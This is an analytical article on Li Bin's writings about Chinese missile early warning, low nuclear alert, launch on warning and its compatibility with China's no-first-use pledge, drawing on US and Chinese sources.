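# Li Bin on Chinese early warning, launch on warning and the risk of automated escalation

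## Li Bin, and how warning time shapes nuclear decisions

Li Bin is a Chinese physicist and professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing who writes on nuclear weapons policy and arms control. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. For decades afterwards it kept a small nuclear force, stored the warheads apart from the missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Satellites and radars that detect missiles in flight make it possible to fire back before the attack lands. Missiles launched in time escape destruction on the ground, but leaders have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and firing on a false one would start a nuclear war. Li has written, sometimes with Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a US think tank), about why China kept its forces at low readiness, what might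 change that, and how new weapons and faster warfare could turn a US–China conflict nuclear.

### Career and writings

Li earned two physics degrees at Peking University, in 1985 and 1988, and a doctorate in 1993 at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons laboratory, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001). His doctoral research examined how arms control could constrain laser weapons for missile defence. He then joined the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, spent two years at MIT and Princeton on a fellowship, and in July 1996 went to Geneva as a technical adviser to the Chinese team in the last round of talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. On his return he set up and directed the institute's arms control division. He left in 1999, founded a small research centre, and by 2001 was moving to Tsinghua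 to run its arms control programme. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Li Bin* lists him as a former senior fellow, and *LI Bin*, from CISS at Tsinghua University, lists him as a professor and non-resident fellow. His writing is good evidence of what a well-placed Chinese expert thinks, but it is not a statement of government policy.

Li has written a general book, *Arms Control Theories and Analysis*, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Li Bin* dates to 2007, and co-edited another, *Strategy and Security: A Technical View*. Four later works bear more directly on warning, alert and escalation:

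- December 2015, alone: Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, explained how Chinese and American experts differ over words such as "security" and "deterrence". The article includes a short account of why China keeps its weapons at low alert.
- 2016, as co-editor with Zhao: Li and Zhao (2016), in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, collected work from the Carnegie project behind that article. In their summary of the book, Li and Zhao noted that other countries' nuclear strategies increasingly influence Chinese thinking.
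- 2017, with Zhao as first author: "The Underappreciated Risks of Entanglement", a chapter in Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017), *Entanglement*. Entanglement means links between nuclear and non-nuclear forces that let a conventional or cyber attack threaten, or seem to threaten, nuclear forces.
- June 2024, alone: Li (2024), in *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible*, argued for such a treaty and named the launch readiness of nuclear forces as one of the things that make states suspect each other.

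For the 2017 chapter, Zhao and Li interviewed Chinese experts in Beijing in the summer of 2016 and held a closed roundtable with senior people from the military, the defence industry, think tanks and universities. They often report what those experts believe, and sometimes disagree with it, so a sentence that begins "Chinese experts believe" is not a statement of Li's view.

None of these works is about artificial intelligence, and very little of what Li has published concerns AI alone. The main text of the 2017 chapter mentions AI once, when Zhao and Li relay a warning from US generals that hypersonic weapons, AI and automated weapons will speed up future wars. Readers have to infer Li's view of automated warning from what he and Zhao wrote about time pressure and misread signals.

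### Warning, launch and readiness

Missile early warning means detecting and tracking missiles in flight with satellites and radars. Strategic warning means judging from mobilization and other preparations that an attack may be coming. The terms are easy to confuse, even in official usage. US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, defined strategic warning in a 2011 instruction as a notice that hostilities "may be imminent", arriving minutes, hours, days or longer before they begin. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes a reviewer's objection that this definition conflates warning of missiles already in the air, which comes in minutes or tens of minutes, with warning from mostly non-technical signs, which comes in hours or days. A government with days of notice can disperse its missiles, raise their readiness or try to talk, but it can do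 much less with only minutes.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Launch under attack is the usual US name for the same option. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis describes it as firing US land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they reach their targets about thirty minutes later. Some writers reserve "launch under attack" for launches that follow stronger confirmation, but "launch on warning" covers both unless an author separates them. Chinese military writing and Pentagon reports use the term "early warning counterstrike" for a posture of this kind.

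The alternative is delayed retaliation, in which a country waits for the attack to land and then fires whatever survives. Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, reported a common belief that China would retaliate only days, or even a week, after a strike. Among the idea's American advocates, one proposed in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) that a US president should be able to order a delayed response, an option the piece calls "decide under attack", arguing that a rushed president might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. Delayed retaliation requires weapons and commanders to survive, but it doesn't depend on accurate sensors as launch on warning does.

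No first use is China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. The pledge alone does not determine when China should launch a retaliatory missile, and whether a launch on warning could break it is disputed. Low alert refers to the physical readiness of a country's nuclear forces, which are kept unready for immediate launch. Kulacki (2019), in *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack*, wrote that China kept its missiles off alert in tunnels and that crews would fit the warheads only after the leadership gave the order to prepare for a launch.

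Most of these can be combined. A country could keep its missiles ready to fire and still plan to wait out an attack, with or without a no-first-use pledge. Low alert and launch on warning cannot operate at the same time, because half an hour is too short to fetch warheads, but a country could move from one to the other. Zhao suggested that China might at least avoid launch on warning in peacetime and adopt it only in a serious crisis. That plan would depend first on strategic warning, to give crews time to fit the warheads, and then on missile early warning.

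### The timeline of an incoming missile

The time leaders have to decide is a remainder. To fire before impact, a country has to fit every step into the flight of the attacking missile:

*time to decide = flight time − time to detect and assess − time to send and carry out the order*

The US system is the best documented. In *All the King's Weapons*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) describes how a warning reaches the president. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. At one of these, the joint US–Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), officers take about two to three minutes to evaluate and confirm the first signals, according to Zhao and Li. Officers then bring in increasingly senior people until they reach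 the president, though in a massive surprise attack they would probably skip the intermediate stages.

Ground radars detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. Radars and infrared satellites work on different physical principles, so a fault or natural effect that produces a false reading in one should not produce one in the other. Requiring warning from both is called dual phenomenology. It is a strong safeguard, but waiting for the radars takes up about a third of a thirty-minute flight. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a launch before any radar data arrived.

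The Pentagon command centre needs about a minute to transmit a launch order. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive it, while submarine missiles take about 15. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. A missile also has to get clear of its base. A 1975 RAND report, released by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles, the US land-based type, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

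To estimate how long the president has to decide, Lewis starts with a thirty-minute flight and first subtracts only the launch procedures, which take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. This leaves 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. After subtracting the time for assessment as well, Lewis leaves the president two to three minutes at best. Knight-Boyle cites expert estimates of under ten minutes from the moment the president hears of the attack, and War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* gives a range of zero to 20 minutes. These estimates seem to differ mostly because each author subtracts different things. Zhao and Li, who cite Lewis's timeline, also give a figure of two to three minutes in their chapter, but theirs is for the warning officers at NORAD.

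The published figures for China are less detailed. Zhao estimated that an intercontinental missile from the United States would take 20 to 30 minutes to arrive, and that Chinese leaders would have about 15 minutes at most after allowing for the time to execute a launch order. He did not break the estimate down. If it assumes a 30-minute flight, then detection, assessment and execution take the other 15 minutes, and a 20-minute flight would leave leaders only five. China may also need more time to decide than the United States, because Zhao and Li think a group of top leaders would most likely decide collectively. They consider this a safeguard against hasty nuclear use, which it is under delayed retaliation. Under launch on warning, however, assembling the group would use up some of the few minutes it had to decide.

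A missile launched from a submarine could leave Chinese leaders even less time to decide. Zhao says such a missile could arrive more quickly but gives no figure. Assessing an alarm and carrying out an order would still take as long, so nearly every minute cut from the flight would be lost from the time for the decision. Under the same assumption as before, a 15-minute flight would leave no time to decide, though radars might detect a nearby launch sooner and give leaders a little more time.

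US planners faced this problem themselves in the 1960s. The National Security Archive collection includes a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles. The history suggested that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might strike US missile sites and prevent a launch. A short missile flight therefore gives a country more reason to want launch on warning but less time to do it safely. A country willing to wait a week before retaliating avoids both problems, provided enough of its force and leadership survives.

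Faster warning also tends to be less accurate. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed divides warning into detecting an event against background noise such as aurora and solar glare, working out whether it threatens anyone, and notifying command centres. Operators can adjust the balance between performing these tasks well and producing false reports, but they can never eliminate false reports. For short-range missiles in a regional war, US commanders choose the fastest report and accept more false ones. For an attack on the American homeland, the standard is nearly the reverse, with "little room for error". A country that faces short missile flight times and plans to launch nuclear weapons on warning would want both the speed of the regional system and the reliability of the strategic one, but the instruction treats speed and reliability as a trade-off.

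### Three readings of a phrase from 2015

On 26 May 2015 the Chinese government published a defence white paper that repeated its no-first-use pledge and, for the first time, stated an aim to "improve strategic early warning" for its nuclear forces. Two days later Zhao published an essay offering three readings of what this might mean. Zhao was the sole author, so the readings are not Li's.

China might want a network of satellites and radars like the American and Russian ones in order to launch on warning. Zhao understood the appeal, since missiles launched before an incoming strike lands would survive it, and Chinese experts were worried about US missile defences and precision conventional weapons. Since 2004, Chinese white papers had also referred to "rapid response" by nuclear forces, which could mean launch on warning or merely retaliating sooner than a week after a strike. Zhao advised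 caution because of the risk of false alarms and because Chinese leaders might not know whether incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads or were aimed at China's nuclear forces. He thought China could use warning to protect its missiles without launching them, by scattering its road-mobile missiles or moving some of them deep underground.

Missile defence would explain the phrase equally well. Interception requires knowing where the incoming missile is, China had already run a few interception tests, and many Chinese technical experts had written that they wanted early warning for this purpose. The drafters may instead have meant strategic warning in the general sense, which comes from watching an adversary mobilize. Zhao found this sensible too, since tensions take time to build and a surprise strike in peacetime is very unlikely. In that case, China had not yet formally committed to a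 full system of satellites and radars.

Zhao did not choose among the three readings, and the wording gave him little basis for doing so. Later construction of infrared satellites could weaken the case for the general reading, because they aren't needed to detect a mobilization. It would be less useful for distinguishing launch on warning from missile defence, since the same sensors serve both, as Zhao noted of the US network. Whether crews keep warheads on the missiles and practise firing at short notice would be better evidence.

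In 2017 Zhao and Li cited the essay in making a narrower claim, that the early-warning system China was developing could lay the groundwork for launch on warning if China's leaders decided to change posture.

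## Li Bin's explanation of China's low alert, and the pressures on it

Li's explanation of low alert takes up one paragraph of his 2015 article, and it starts from a word. English speakers usually separate security, which concerns deliberate attacks, from safety, which concerns accidents and natural disasters. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. From this Li builds an argument that runs roughly as follows:

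1. Attacks and accidents are sometimes tangled together, so a government should manage them together. China's "comprehensive security" doctrine rests on this idea.
2. A government that thinks this way will weigh the military power of its nuclear weapons against their safety. Leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have long criticised a "purely military viewpoint" that considers only military effects.
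3. Higher alert might strengthen deterrence.
4. Higher alert would also raise the risk of an accidental launch and other safety problems.
5. Weighing these effects together can explain why China chose low alert.

Li writes only that this reason "can explain" China's low alert, and he cites no document in which Chinese leaders gave it. His argument also assumes, without saying so, that the added danger of accidents outweighs the added deterrence. Other parts of the article partly support this assumption. Li writes that the Chinese see no use for nuclear weapons in conventional wars and that a small force is enough if it can survive. If the weapons only have to retaliate, and enough of them would survive an attack, firing them quickly adds little.

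The word itself probably explains less. English speakers can also weigh accidents against deterrence, and American advocates of delayed retaliation do. The outcome of the trade-off could also change. If fewer Chinese weapons would survive an attack, high alert would become more valuable, and a government could raise its alert level without caring any less about safety. Li doesn't draw this conclusion in the article, but much of his other work describes US programmes that would reduce the number of surviving Chinese weapons.

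### Technical lagging and the neutron bomb

Li also argues that China develops military technologies it may never use because it fears "technical lagging", in which other countries master a military technology and China does not. He traces this fear to the First Opium War, when Western powers with better weapons invaded China. In his account, technical lagging is one of the "challenges" that Chinese analysts look for, which are dangerous situations in which China is vulnerable, whether the causes are foreign or domestic. American analysts, he argues, look instead for threats, meaning enemies with the capability and intention to do harm.

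His main example is the neutron bomb, a battlefield nuclear weapon with enhanced radiation. In his introduction to Li and Zhao's 2016 book, Li explains that Chinese policymakers worried it might be the next generation of weapon after the hydrogen bomb. China therefore mastered the technology, then decided not to manufacture or deploy the weapon because of its no-first-use policy. China researched missile defence for a similar reason. After the United States launched its Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, China started a national technology programme, the 863 Plan, which included tracking American progress. Li calls what China feared a "science surprise". He adds that such research did not mean China had decided to build a missile defence.

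Li does not apply this reasoning to early warning in either work. If applied, it would suggest that China might build infrared satellites and large radars because the United States and Russia have them, without planning to launch on warning. This is a fair caution against inferring a nuclear posture from a research programme, but it works less well for a finished network with crews on duty. China never added the neutron bomb to its arsenal, whereas a working sensor network is already in use, and China would be refraining only from launching on its data.

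Li's article also gives a reason to doubt that this kind of restraint will last. He writes that if China has the latest military technologies available, it can deploy them "when necessary". China could therefore later deploy a technology that it mastered for fear of lagging behind. The idea that China masters technologies for this reason is also hard to test in advance, because any programme fits it until China deploys the result.

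### How a small force lost its cover

Li wrote about the pressures on China's force well before he explained its low alert. In a 2001 paper on US missile defence, published in the newsletter of Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, he described how about twenty Chinese missiles could deter the United States. The missiles stood in silos, and a US first strike could probably destroy every one that American intelligence had located. But Beijing neither confirmed nor denied outside estimates of their number, so American planners could not rule out having missed a few. Li called this "quantitative ambiguity". In his account, the deterrent came from the possible error in the American count, and building more missiles did not by itself strengthen it.

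Li judged how large the error had to be by looking at Korea and Vietnam, two wars the United States left without winning after tens of thousands of American casualties. A one-megaton warhead on a large city would cause many more than that, so overlooking a few missiles would be a large enough error.

Even a thin missile defence undermines this reasoning, because it should be able to stop a few missiles. The Clinton administration's plan began with 100 interceptors in Alaska. Li assumed two would be used against each incoming warhead, so the system could destroy 50. He then estimated how many long-range weapons China would need for a credible minimum deterrent, with and without the defence. The figures below are for the largest US arsenal he considered, with 1,400 warheads on land-based missiles and 2,130 on submarines.

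| Chinese deployment | No US missile defence | 100 US interceptors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missiles in silos | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Mobile missiles confined to a road or railway | 167 | 217 |
| Mobile missiles able to leave the road | 22 | 72 |
| Missiles on submarines | 30 | 80 |

Mobility matters far more than the number of weapons. A force that can scatter off the road needs 22 weapons, while a silo force needs 1,200. Missile defence adds 50 weapons to each requirement, which makes little difference for silos but more than triples the off-road force. The submarine figure looks too low. Li assumed that only a third of the submarines would be at sea and safe, so 80 weapons would leave about 27 survivors, fewer than the interceptors could destroy. On that assumption, China would need around 180.

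Li returned to the subject in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis‑à‑vis China* (2024), written with Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who is now also at Tsinghua. The paper examines three US programmes that could contribute to damage limitation, meaning efforts to destroy or intercept an opponent's nuclear weapons so that fewer arrive. Li and Wu take what they call a "materialist" approach, asking what each programme could technically do to China's forces and setting aside what Washington says it is for. This avoids an argument about intentions, but it also means that their findings cannot show that the United States is trying to disarm China.

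They put the two countries' total inventories at 5,244 US warheads and 500 Chinese ones. They argue that with a gap that wide, changing either number by half would have little effect on how much of China's force survived a first strike. In their view, the United States' ability to find China's weapons matters more.

The arithmetic on missile defence has changed since 2001. The US system now has 44 to 64 interceptors, and Li and Wu assume four per warhead, so 64 could engage only 16 warheads. They argue that this should be compared with the number China would have left after a US first strike, rather than with its full inventory of 500. How much the interceptors matter depends on a number they don't give. If a few warheads are enough to deter, as Li assumed in 2001, China would need about 20 survivors to get some through even if the defence destroyed all 16 it engaged. That is 4 percent of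 the inventory, though not every Chinese warhead is on a missile that can reach the United States. In the 2016 introduction Li used a tougher standard from the classic theory of strategic stability, roughly 100 surviving weapons. Getting 100 through would take 116 survivors, or 23 percent of the inventory, so China's position looks much more precarious by that standard.

Decoys could help Chinese warheads get past missile defences. A light balloon that looks like a warhead from the front can be mistaken for one by a radar ahead of it, and the defender then has to waste interceptors. But the radar of the US missile defence system in South Korea would view Chinese warheads from behind, where a cheap decoy might look different. China could disguise the back as well, at extra cost.

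The other two programmes would affect how many weapons survived in the first place. Chinese submarines have to pass through straits where the United States and its allies can place sensors, and Li and Wu cite a 2009 US Navy assessment that the Type 094 missile submarine was noisier than Cold War Soviet ones. Submarines are safer if they stay close to home, but from waters near Qingdao China's newest submarine missile can reach only the north-western edge of the mainland United States. Li and Wu add that artificial intelligence and unmanned vessels are giving the US Navy new ways to hunt submarines.

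Radar satellites are the danger to mobile launchers on land. Clouds and darkness hide a launcher from cameras, but not from a radar that filters out echoes from stationary ground and keeps those from moving objects. Designs from around 2000 called for some twenty satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. Each could follow a launcher for more than ten minutes before the next took over. The United States had not managed to deploy such a system when Li and Wu wrote, though it had revived the effort. This kind of radar would also lose a launcher that stopped moving, a limitation Li and Wu do not discuss.

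Li almost certainly also wrote the most recent account, *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay for Brookings, the Washington think tank. The writer counts himself among the "technical experts" and cites Li's textbook in support. One of his sources dates from 31 May 2025, so the essay is from mid-2025 or later. It says outright that quantitative ambiguity alone stopped being sufficient as US detection improved, and that China responded by turning to mobile missiles on land and at sea. It also discusses Golden Dome, the missile defence system that the Trump administration announced. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese arms control researcher, called it the first US strategic defence openly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Washington had at least offered assurances about North Korea before, though many Chinese experts never believed them.

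### Quick launch among the remedies

Li considers quick launch as a remedy only in the 2001 paper. There he listed ten possible Chinese responses to missile defence, including more missiles, several warheads per missile, decoys, stealth, manoeuvring warheads and mobile launchers. The last was to put the weapons on "hair-trigger alert", which he explained as launch on warning. He gave this option one short paragraph and neither recommended it nor ruled it out. He noted that US negotiators had described the practice as destabilising in talks with Russia, and that it required reliable early-warning systems that China "may not currently possess".

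Li's four main requirements for any response were that it be feasible, visible to the Americans, affordable, and moderate enough not to make other countries fear China. He did not assess hair-trigger alert against these requirements, but it would not have been feasible without sensors, and it would have been hard to present as moderate. Mobile missiles fit the requirements better. They were already the main goal of Chinese modernization, and they would make other countermeasures more effective.

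Neither the 2024 article nor the Brookings essay mentions launch on warning as a Chinese option. In the article, Li and Wu discuss hiding and moving weapons, quieter submarines and decoys. The essay covers mobility and, in general terms, a larger arsenal. Li's views on arsenal size are hard to reconcile. He and Wu wrote that survivability is not sensitive to the size of the arsenals, yet in the Brookings essay he says growth in China's arsenal generally helps secure its ability to retaliate. He may mean growth of much more than half, or growth in mobile forces, but he doesn't explain.

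The omission matters because quick launch would solve the problem Li and Wu describe. They reject comparing 16 interceptable warheads with China's whole arsenal because a first strike would destroy most of that arsenal. If China fired its ready missiles before the strike landed, the comparison would be roughly right, and a small defence would face a large salvo. China could also use missiles in known silos, and the ability of satellites to track mobile launchers would matter much less. Mobility and concealment protect fewer weapons than quick launch would, but they let leaders wait until they know what has happened. A larger force also gives leaders time, provided enough of it survives. Launch on warning gives up that time and brings back the accident risk at the centre of Li's 2015 argument.

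Cunningham and Fravel (2015) also noted, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, that US capabilities might push China either to expand its force or to abandon its existing strategy for a posture such as launch on warning.

### Preference or technical weakness

Given all this, China may have kept its forces at low alert because it had no early-warning network, and experts like Li may have come up with the cultural explanation in his 2015 article afterwards. His 2001 paper lends this some support, because in it he named missing technology as the obstacle to launch on warning and did not mention accidental launch. If China was cautious only because it lacked the technology, its caution should fade as its sensors improve.

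According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about false negatives, such as missing a real attack, while US military analysts had different priorities. In November 2025, a National Defense University publication praised a research director in the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command and control. According to the Jamestown article, Chinese researchers are still aware of the risk of false alarms.

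The best reply on Li's behalf is that a lack of sensors explains why China could not launch on warning, but not why it kept its warheads off its missiles. A country without sensors can still keep them on, and doing so would have let China retaliate sooner and spared crews from bringing warheads to the launchers after an attack. China went without these advantages for decades, which suggests that its leaders wanted something else more. That could have been safety, as Li says. It could equally have been tight political control over the weapons, which low alert also provides and which has nothing to do with the meaning of *anquan*. The reply therefore makes it unlikely that technical weakness alone explains China's low alert, but it doesn't establish Li's explanation. A better test is whether China keeps its warheads off its missiles in peacetime once it has a choice, and that depends on what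 it has built since.

By 2017 Li was discussing the possibility that China might give up low alert. In their chapter for Acton and colleagues, Zhao and Li reported that some military experts wanted China to abandon it in peacetime and consider launch on warning. Their source was *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book from Beijing's Military Science Press. They presented the proposal as a sign of growing Western influence on Chinese nuclear thinking, which fits Li's view that low alert had Chinese roots. Li's work on missile defence suggests a simpler motive, that the experts feared too few weapons would survive.

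Zhao and Li judged that early warning could lay the groundwork for such a shift if China's leaders decided to make it. They gave no probability or date, and they did not endorse the change. A page earlier, they had described a strong consensus among Chinese experts that China would never use nuclear weapons without absolute confirmation that nuclear weapons had already struck it. Launch on warning would mean firing before such confirmation was possible, so either the consensus was weaker than they thought or the military experts did not share it.

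## Whether China has adopted launch on warning, and whether it fits no first use

By 2026 China had infrared warning satellites, large radars and hundreds of new missile silos. As far as outside analysts can tell, it still kept nearly all its warheads off its missiles. It can probably launch on warning in a rudimentary way, but it does not appear ready to do so on an ordinary day, and outsiders don't know whether it would in a crisis. Arguments about whether China "has" launch on warning often fail to distinguish between what it is able to do, what it is ready to do day to day, and what it would do in a crisis.

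### Sensors, silos and exercises

The most detailed official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The department judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an early warning counterstrike capability and would keep refining it for the rest of the decade, which implies that the capability is unfinished. China probably launched two more infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars with a range of thousands of kilometres can then corroborate the alert.

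If leaders trusted the satellites alone, an alert four minutes into a thirty-minute flight would leave 26 minutes to assess the attack, decide and launch. Waiting for the radars would leave much less time. A missile that covers 10,000 kilometres in thirty minutes crosses the last 3,000 in about nine, and the launch has to fit into those nine.

The department also reported that China had likely loaded more than 100 silos in its three northern fields with solid-fuel missiles, very likely for early warning counterstrike. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 320 silos in those fields. They found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though crews could have done the work unseen. They can reproduce the Pentagon's total of just over 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. This supports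 the loading claim only weakly, because it assumes the Pentagon's total is correct.

Li's 2001 estimate that a silo-based deterrent would need 1,200 missiles is a reason to connect the new silos with quick launch. By that estimate, 320 silos would serve China poorly if it planned to wait out an attack, and much better if it launched the missiles before the attack landed. Kristensen and colleagues list several other possible motives, including overcoming missile defences and national prestige. Li does not seem to have commented on the silo fields since their discovery in 2021, or on early warning counterstrike, though he may have done so in Chinese or in talks. His July 2025 Brookings essay does not mention the silos.

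PLA exercises offer some evidence of a launch-on-warning posture. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the U.S. Department of Defense took as a sign that China could launch several silo missiles rapidly. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 2021 drill in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire on the spot. The Chinese account did not specify whether the unit was nuclear, and the commander's departure from procedure suggests that firing under attack was not yet routine for such units.

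China's September 2024 launch of a missile from Hainan into the Pacific is weaker evidence. One American analyst suggested it simulated an early warning counterstrike. The Defense Department, which identified the missile as a road-mobile type, thought China was probably rehearsing a wartime show of force and testing the missile at full range.

### Peacetime posture and crisis option

A missile in a silo is not ready for nuclear retaliation until it has a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from the launchers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that about 24 Chinese warheads were on missiles. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report, some units were at heightened readiness and the rest kept launchers, missiles and warheads separate.

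Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had put in place all three elements of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture:

- sensors that can detect, characterise and track an incoming nuclear strike;
- alerted nuclear forces that can launch at short notice;
- a command system that can process the warning, reach a decision and send out the order.

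They nevertheless concluded that the PLA did not appear to have shifted to the posture yet.

Li's explanation of low alert has some support. China now has sensors but still keeps most of its warheads in storage, so a lack of technology cannot be the whole reason. But the rival explanation, tight political control, has gained support too. Xi Jinping has purged senior Rocket Force officers since 2023, and US intelligence found that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that the military holds warheads in normal times. It may also be too early to tell, since all three silo fields were still under construction.

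China's alert level could rise quickly in a crisis. Its April 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty describes "a moderate level of alert" in normal circumstances. Under a nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would order a higher one. Outside analysts describe six stages. The first is day-to-day readiness, and the next two speed up launch preparations and bring the missile bases to maximum readiness. The fourth authorises designated base commanders to launch once they receive a formal order, the fifth sets the launch timing, and the sixth is the order itself.

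Crews would presumably fit the warheads at some point in this sequence. Brigades at the silo fields can probably do this on site, and underground installations at two of the fields, Yumen and Hami, might store the warheads nearby. China could therefore keep its missiles on low alert in peacetime and still be able to launch on warning by the time a crisis turned into war, as Zhao suggested in 2015. The published stages are consistent with this but don't require it.

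Cheng (2025) goes further than Logan and Saunders. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Cheng judges that China is "likely adopting" early warning counterstrike, partly because of what its military writes. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* described launching before enemy warheads land. The 2020 edition dropped that passage but called for relatively high alert and a fast launch once the order comes. Cheng thinks this suggests that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to fire before impact. The passage might equally have been dropped because the idea lost favour or became too sensitive to print.

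Even if Cheng's reading is right, nobody outside China knows how many silos would take part, how much confirmation leaders would demand, or whether anyone below Xi could order a launch. The danger would depend on these choices. Cheng doubts that Xi would delegate the decision in advance, given how far he has centralised power.

Kristensen and colleagues are more reluctant to infer any new posture. They argue that the silos and sensors could help China disperse its force and fire quickly during a crisis without firing on warning. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, also sees continuity, and argues that the force has grown because China's leaders now judge that they face a different main adversary. That may well explain the number of weapons, but it explains less about when China would fire them, because a country can pursue the same strategy of retaliation by waiting or by launching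 early.

### What Chinese officials have said

The clearest official statement came in October 2019 from Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry. At a conference in Shenzhen, he called on all nuclear-armed states to abandon launch on warning. According to Kulacki, when asked about a proposal from researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science that China adopt the policy, Fu replied that he thought it would be incompatible with no first use. President Vladimir Putin had recently announced that Russia was helping China with a warning system, and Fu added that such a project would not imply a change of posture.

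The disagreement between Fu and the academy's textbook shows that the question was open in Beijing, at least among officials and military scholars. Neither source settles it, because Fu spoke as a diplomat with no command over missiles and the textbook is not government policy.

Later statements have left the question open. A November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated the no-first-use pledge and, according to Cheng, the aim of improving early warning. The Edge Singapore reported that when reporters asked about the loaded silos that December, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not directly address them and accused Washington of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own forces. In the April 2026 treaty report, China promised a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack". That sounds like retaliation after impact, but a government could also apply it to an attack still in flight.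 No official seems to have repeated or withdrawn Fu's judgement since.

### Whether a launch on warning is first use

The 2013 textbook would permit a launch on warning only after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles at China. It argues that China would then be retaliating, which is compatible with no first use. The reasoning holds even if "use" means an explosion rather than a launch, because the enemy's missiles took off earlier and would normally land first. Writers at the Rocket Force's engineering university go further and define early warning counterstrike as a response to an adversary's first strike, which makes it compatible by definition.

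In practice the condition can fail because the alarm is false or because the missiles are real but conventional. In either case China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even if by mistake. Dual phenomenology gives some protection against false alarms but little against mistaking a conventional warhead for a nuclear one, since neither satellites nor radars can tell them apart. Kulacki does not report Fu's reasons, but the risk of such mistakes is the strongest argument for Fu's position.

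In their chapter for Acton and colleagues, Zhao and Li reported an assurance that China would wait for absolute confirmation of a nuclear strike before retaliating. This is believable under delayed retaliation, because China would know before responding whether a nuclear weapon had exploded, so neither a false alarm nor a conventional warhead can lead it to break its no-first-use pledge by accident. Under launch on warning, China would have to judge whether an attack was nuclear while the missiles were still in flight. Its pledge would then be only a promise not to knowingly use nuclear weapons first, and other countries would have to rely on a Chinese warning system they cannot inspect.

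China could preserve some of the assurance by treating launch on warning as an option and waiting whenever there was doubt. But the system is meant for the minutes when China may lose its missiles if it waits, so the pressure to launch despite the doubt would be strong.

In a 2020 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Zhao argued that launch on warning would be risky even if it did not violate the no-first-use pledge, because leaders might have no time to establish who had attacked and on what scale. He also thought the gain would be small, because mobile missiles and submarines were already making China more confident that it could retaliate after a strike. The silos weaken the second argument, because a larger share of the force is now at fixed locations.

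### A conventional missile and a mixed base

Suppose that during a war over Taiwan a US conventional missile is heading for a base of DF-26s, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads and can reach US bases on Guam. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them, so most of the launchers probably have conventional missions and would be obvious targets. One brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

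If the incoming missiles are conventional, the rule in the 2013 text does not allow China to launch, but its leaders would not know what the missiles carried. They would have to guess from the number of missiles, where they came from and where they were going. Hundreds of ballistic missiles flying from the United States towards the silo fields would almost certainly be nuclear. A few missiles approaching a DF-26 base could be carrying nuclear or conventional warheads. The argument that launch on warning is compatible with no first use is therefore most convincing for a massive attack on the silos and weakest for a small attack on a DF-26 base, where China could be sure of keeping its pledge only by waiting. China might lose the base by waiting, but it would still be able to retaliate.

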